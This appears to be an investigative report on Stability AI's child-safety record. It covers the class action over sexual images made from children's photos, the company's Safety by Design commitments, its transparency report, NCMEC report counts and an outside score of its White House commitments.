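Stability AI has also released an open-weight video model, which it described in a technical paper in November 2023, two months after signing the White House commitments. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention in the paper of filtering explicit images from the training data or testing for explicit output, though the model's licence forbids sexual imagery made without consent. The company may have taken steps it did not report. The researchers asked the developers of ten open video models for details, but Stability AI did not reply, and only one other developer did.

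Their evidence of how people use this model is mixed. When they searched Reddit for the ten models, this model accounted for 46 per cent of the results in adult forums and 24 per cent in general ones. On the model-sharing website, its share was slightly lower among explicit models than among the rest.

### The class action in California

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in the Northern District of California in March 2026 over sexual images made from photographs of them. In July the plaintiffs amended the complaint to add Stability AI as a defendant, and two more people, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, joined the suit, alleging that men used Grok to turn childhood photographs of them into CSAM. The claim against Stability AI concerns the Tennessee teenagers. According to the complaint, as quoted by Michigan Public, the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing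 tools".

That sentence does not specify the model version, which could matter a good deal because Stability AI did not publish the version 1 weights. Whoever built the app may also have modified the model.

Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing the plaintiffs, alleges that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset "known to contain CSAM". It also alleges that when a version with stronger restrictions was less popular, the company removed them from its next release. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports a more specific claim, that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 despite knowing that the model's training data included CSAM.

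There is little public evidence that Stability AI knew LAION-5B contained CSAM. Thiel confirmed its presence sixteen months after the first release. The dataset's creators had warned of abusive material before then, which should have alerted Stability AI to a risk but does not prove that it knew. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument that the company could foresee the misuse, because it said it filtered version 2 to prevent CSAM.

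The allegation that Stability AI stripped restrictions is partly documented. The company's model cards show that it loosened the filter for version 2.1, but the case against SDXL rests on inference. Annika Martin, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told NPR that the company knew how to rein in the misuse and "chose not to for profit". The order of events is consistent with her claim, but no internal document made public so far confirms it.

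The plaintiffs accuse both companies of negligence, defective product design, creating a public nuisance, producing CSAM and benefiting from sex trafficking. They sue under state law, the federal Trafficking Victims Protection Act and Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child sexual exploitation sue for damages. Of these claims, defective design fits the history of version 2 best, because the plaintiffs can point to a safer model that Stability AI built. The claim that the company produced CSAM looks harder to prove, because another person made the images with another developer's app.

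The lawyers want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs someone has turned into sexually explicit content with an app built on Stability AI's models. They are asking for damages and a court order requiring stronger safeguards.

Stability AI did not respond to CyberScoop. It told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong". It said it had "implemented robust safeguards" and regularly worked with civil society groups and other technology companies to strengthen them. In the remarks NPR published, the company did not explain why it had loosened the filter after version 2.0 or address the claim that the app used its models.

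## The safeguards Stability AI promised, and what it reported

On 23 April 2024, Stability AI and eight other AI companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, adopted the Safety by Design principles, which aim to prevent the sexual abuse of children with generative AI. Two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, had organised the initiative, so Stability AI could cite it to support its 2026 statement to NPR that it regularly worked with civil society groups on safety. Thorn (2024) lists Stability AI among the companies that helped write the underlying paper, so the company presumably understood what the principles would require of a developer that gives its models away.

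### Twenty measures

The principles cover developing, deploying and maintaining a model. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* adds twenty specific measures the company said it would take, and most are far easier to check than the White House pledge to protect children.

Stability AI promised that, while developing its models, it would avoid data with a known risk of containing CSAM, and would find, remove and report any that got in. It would keep images of children apart from adult sexual content in its training data so that models could not learn to combine them. It also promised to test its models for misuse and, by default, to include provenance data in "any image or video that our models output" to identify it as AI-made.

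At deployment, Stability AI would check requests and results for abusive material, give users a way to report problems, and assess models before hosting them, working with the police where possible. People who asked for CSAM would see a prevention message, and model cards would have a child-safety section. After deployment, the company would monitor public sources for misuse of its models, keep its safeguards up to date, and identify AI-generated files in its reports to NCMEC.

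Stability AI qualified some of its principles but not the measures that follow from them. In the principles, for instance, it promised only to "endeavor" to provide a child-safety section and to consider watermarks where technically feasible. Since the company introduced the list of measures as a way to "ensure tangible action", it is fair to hold the company to the firmer wording of that list.

The agreement also required Stability AI to publish a progress update every year, starting in 2025, according to the company's announcement. The White House had not asked for this under its seventh commitment.

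### Partnerships with child-safety bodies

Stability AI joined the Internet Watch Foundation on 8 July 2024. According to IWF (2024), membership gave the company access to the charity's Hash List of confirmed abuse images. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium the month before, so it could not have used this list to screen that model's training data before release, although it may have used another.

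Stability AI has given two dates for joining Pathways, a free advice programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse. In its transparency report, the company gave the date as July 2024. When it announced its full membership of the coalition on 11 February 2026, it wrote that it had joined Pathways in 2025 (Kim, 2026, *Stability AI Joins Tech Coalition to Combat Child Exploitation*). The earlier date is more likely because the company gave it sooner after the event and named the month, but the conflict remains unresolved. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* lists Stability AI among thirteen companies that became full members in 2025, but does not date its entry to Pathways.

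On its safety page, Stability AI also lists the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a nonprofit that works to prevent online sexual exploitation, as a partner, and says it helped create a Safety by Design Toolkit with eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The page gives no date for either collaboration, and the company's transparency report does not mention them, so they may have begun after the report.

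### The search of the training data

Stability AI's first transparency report covers April 2024 to April 2025 and was online by October 2025. The company says that it filters training data with NSFW classifiers, and that it found no CSAM when it checked "a subset of our current training data" against hash lists from Thorn and the IWF. It reports the amount of CSAM detected in its training datasets as "0%".

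A reader who sees only that figure could easily think the company had searched everything. Stability AI does not disclose how large the subset was or how it chose the images, and both matter. Thiel found one suspected entry in every 1.8 million in LAION-5B. At that rate, a random sample of a million images would more likely than not contain none, even if nobody had cleaned the dataset. The word "current" also suggests that the search left out the data behind older models, the ones known to have a problem.

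A more favourable explanation for the result is that Stability AI may have run its NSFW classifiers first, removing most of the known abuse images before it checked the data against hash lists. But uncatalogued images could have passed both checks. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), an overview of the initiative's first year, warns that general adult-content filters can miss features specific to CSAM, such as low production quality and attempts to hide where an image was made.

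Other signatories described wider searches. *Safety by Design*, Thorn's review of the companies' progress (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), records Meta's statement that it filters all its datasets for CSAM except those that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms with their own screening. Google reported that it found CSAM while preparing training data in 2025 and informed NCMEC. A developer that searches thoroughly may therefore report more CSAM, and look worse, than one that searches little.

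Stability AI does not say in the web version of its report whether it separates images of children from adult sexual content. A strict enough NSFW filter could serve the same purpose, but the company gives neither the cut-off it uses nor the classifier's error rate.

### Testing without making illegal images

Stability AI reports that it tested all its models for the ability to produce CSAM and found no related problems. The tests prompted the models for adult nudity and sexual activity. Companies have a good reason to use such a proxy, because American federal law forbids creating CSAM even to test a safety system, as Meta pointed out to Portnoff and Simpson.

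The proxy is sensible because a model that cannot depict a naked adult will probably struggle to depict a naked child. However, the test could miss sexualised images of clothed children, which Portnoff and Simpson also count as exploitation material. The result is also ambiguous, because Stability AI says it retrains any model that shows harmful capabilities before releasing it. "0%" could therefore mean that no model ever had a problem or that none still had one at release. The company does not give the number of models, the number of requests or its standard for a failure.

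Testing with a British law enforcement unit provides better evidence. The Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team helped to test Stable Diffusion 3 before release, and Stability AI says that nobody managed to generate CSAM. This brought in outside specialists and kept the promise to work with the police where possible. But the account comes from the company, which does not say how many attempts the testers made or mention a similar exercise for the more powerful 3.5 series.

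Both kinds of test also apply only to the model as Stability AI supplied it, and not to versions that users have fine-tuned.

### Thirteen reports to NCMEC

On its hosted services, Stability AI filters written requests, checks uploaded images against Thorn's database of known CSAM, and scans images and videos for explicit content. Moderators review flagged material and a sample of the rest. Over the year, the company sent 13 reports to NCMEC. It notes that one user could account for several reports, for example by trying to upload more than one image.

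The figure shows that Stability AI has a working process for detecting and reporting at least some abuse. The company does not publish the number of users, requests or blocked attempts, so readers cannot tell how common abuse was. The figure also excludes everything people make with downloaded models. In July 2024 Stability AI said its models had been downloaded 178 million times from Hugging Face.

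Other companies' totals look very different, partly because they count different things. The figures below come from Stability AI's report and from what the companies told Portnoff and Simpson.

| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | 13 reports | CSAM detected on its hosted services, including attempted uploads |
| Anthropic | 859 reports | CSAM that users uploaded |
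| Google | More than 600 instances | Apparent CSAM that users uploaded with requests to its AI products in 2024 |
| An image-generation service | 3,302 reports | Written requests for abusive material |
| A model-sharing platform | 191 reports | AI-generated CSAM made with models it hosts |

Anthropic's models did not produce images in this period, so none of its 859 reports concerned an image they had made. The image-generation service reported people for what they typed and had no system for detecting CSAM in uploads or results. If Stability AI had reported every abusive request in the same way, its total might have been much higher. The companies also differ in size and in how many of their users upload pictures.

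Better detection can raise a company's count even if its users behave no worse. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports, including 2,018 from a classifier for previously unknown CSAM, a kind of tool it was still looking for when it reported the 859. OpenAI reported 126,597 for the same six months on its *Trust & transparency* page. These numbers are too recent to compare directly with Stability AI's 13, but they suggest that a low count doesn't prove that a service is safe.

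Even NCMEC's own categories can mislead, because its reporting form has a single box for generative AI, which companies tick for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph found in training data. Amazon filed 380,000 reports after scanning its training data for known images, with settings so broad that many of the matches were false. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn described how journalists and politicians took these reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of that year's 1.5 million AI-related reports to scans of training data. Of the remainder, more than 182,000 involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made CSAM.

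Stability AI also says that no users reported CSAM-related problems with its models. This figure means very little, because the person most likely to see an abusive image on a private service is the one who asked for it. The model-sharing platform, where users can see one another's work, received 13,156 such reports.

### What is missing for the open models

Stability AI has not kept its promise to attach a provenance record to everything its models output. Images and videos made through its hosted interface carry a signed record of the model that produced them, under a standard called C2PA, but the company acknowledges in its report that its openly released models add no such record. As of November 2026, its safety page still described these records only for hosted services.

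Police need to know whether an image shows a real child who may be in danger, and offenders prefer open models. A C2PA record would be of limited help because anyone can strip it from the file's metadata. A watermark embedded in the image is harder to remove, but Stability AI says the watermarks it tried made its images worse. Meta has published research on a method for images from open models, so a solution may be possible, but Thorn found that almost no open release included provenance measures. Stability AI is therefore typical of open developers in this respect, though most of them had not promised to do better.

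There is less evidence about the model cards. Stability AI says in its report that the cards are available online, but not whether they contain the promised child-safety section. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the card for version 3.5 mentioned red-teaming. They looked for published results of tests for severe risks, including risks to children, and had found none from Stability AI by the end of 2024.

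The web version of the transparency report also omits several smaller promises: to show prevention messages to people who seek CSAM, to gradually release models whose risks are unknown, and to mark AI-generated files in reports to NCMEC. Stability AI may have kept all of these promises without mentioning them, but a progress update should let readers check each one.

As of November 2026, Stability AI does not appear to have published a second annual report, which would cover the year to April 2026. The report is not necessarily late, since the company promised only one a year and the first took up to six months to appear. If Stability AI does not publish it by the end of December, it will have missed its second deadline.

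### Thorn's review was not an audit

Thorn published its review of the signatories on 21 October 2025. Companies could answer a survey, link to their own report, or both. Those that took the survey could also let Thorn compare what they had done with what they had promised, and Thorn listed any shortfalls under the heading "Not Yet Implemented".

Stability AI chose to link to its own report, and Thorn's review contains no analysis of the company's shortfalls. This does not show that Stability AI had none, since Thorn did not audit or independently confirm any company's information. Mistral AI, which accepted such an analysis, looks worse in the review because Thorn noted that its model cards had no child-safety section. Thorn also supplies the hash-matching service that Stability AI uses, so it would not have been an entirely independent reviewer.

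Thorn's general conclusions still apply to Stability AI. Thorn wants developers to give open-weight models the same safeguards as closed ones, including clean training data, a way for users to report problems, and documented testing for misuse. It also asks them to fund research into protections that still work after someone modifies the model. Stability AI describes some testing and data filtering for its open models, but no research into such protections.

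### Staff, research and an outside score

Stability AI has safety staff. Ella Irwin was its senior vice-president of integrity in 2024, and the Tech Coalition's report for 2025 quotes Patricia Wood as head of integrity operations and harm prevention. Their department tests models and moderates content, with help from outside moderators. The company says that test results "inform our deployment decisions", which suggests some influence over releases. It has not said how many people work on safety, what their budget is, or whether they can stop a launch.

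Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using only what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Stability AI met 11 of the 30, or 36.7 per cent, compared with an average of 53 per cent. Only Apple scored lower, though several companies tied with Stability AI.

Stability AI received one point out of four on the seventh commitment, which covers societal risks. It tied with Adobe, Nvidia and Scale AI for the lowest score, and the average was 55 per cent.

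| Question | Stability AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it empower its trust and safety team? | No | No evidence of resources or authority |
| Does it advance AI safety research? | No | No relevant research or tools found |
| Does it advance privacy? | No | No relevant evidence found |
| Does it protect children? | Yes | Partnerships with Thorn and All Tech Is Human |

Stability AI's point for protecting children is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Stability AI earned the point largely by making another promise, when it joined the Safety by Design initiative.

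Stability AI failed the question on safety teams, but so did every other company except Google and Inflection, including OpenAI, the highest scorer overall. The privacy test, which Stability AI also failed, covered text generated by language models and the storage of user data, so part of it hardly applies to a company known for images. The failure on research is harder to excuse, because research on societal risks is in the commitment's heading and most of the other companies had published research on AI safety. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that open models help outsiders to study safety, but did not count this as research by Stability AI. They also found no public discussion by the company of how its flagship model affected fairness or bias.

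Companies may do more than they disclose, and the cut-off came before Stability AI's transparency report. That report would probably not have changed the score on the seventh commitment, because it adds detail about protecting children, for which the company already had the point, but does not disclose the safety team's authority or any published research. In April 2024 Stability AI promised to invest in research on the use of generative AI for child sexual abuse. Its report mentions classifiers built in-house and continuing work on watermarks, but gives no spending figure. The much less well-known image-generation service in Thorn's review reported spending $244,000.
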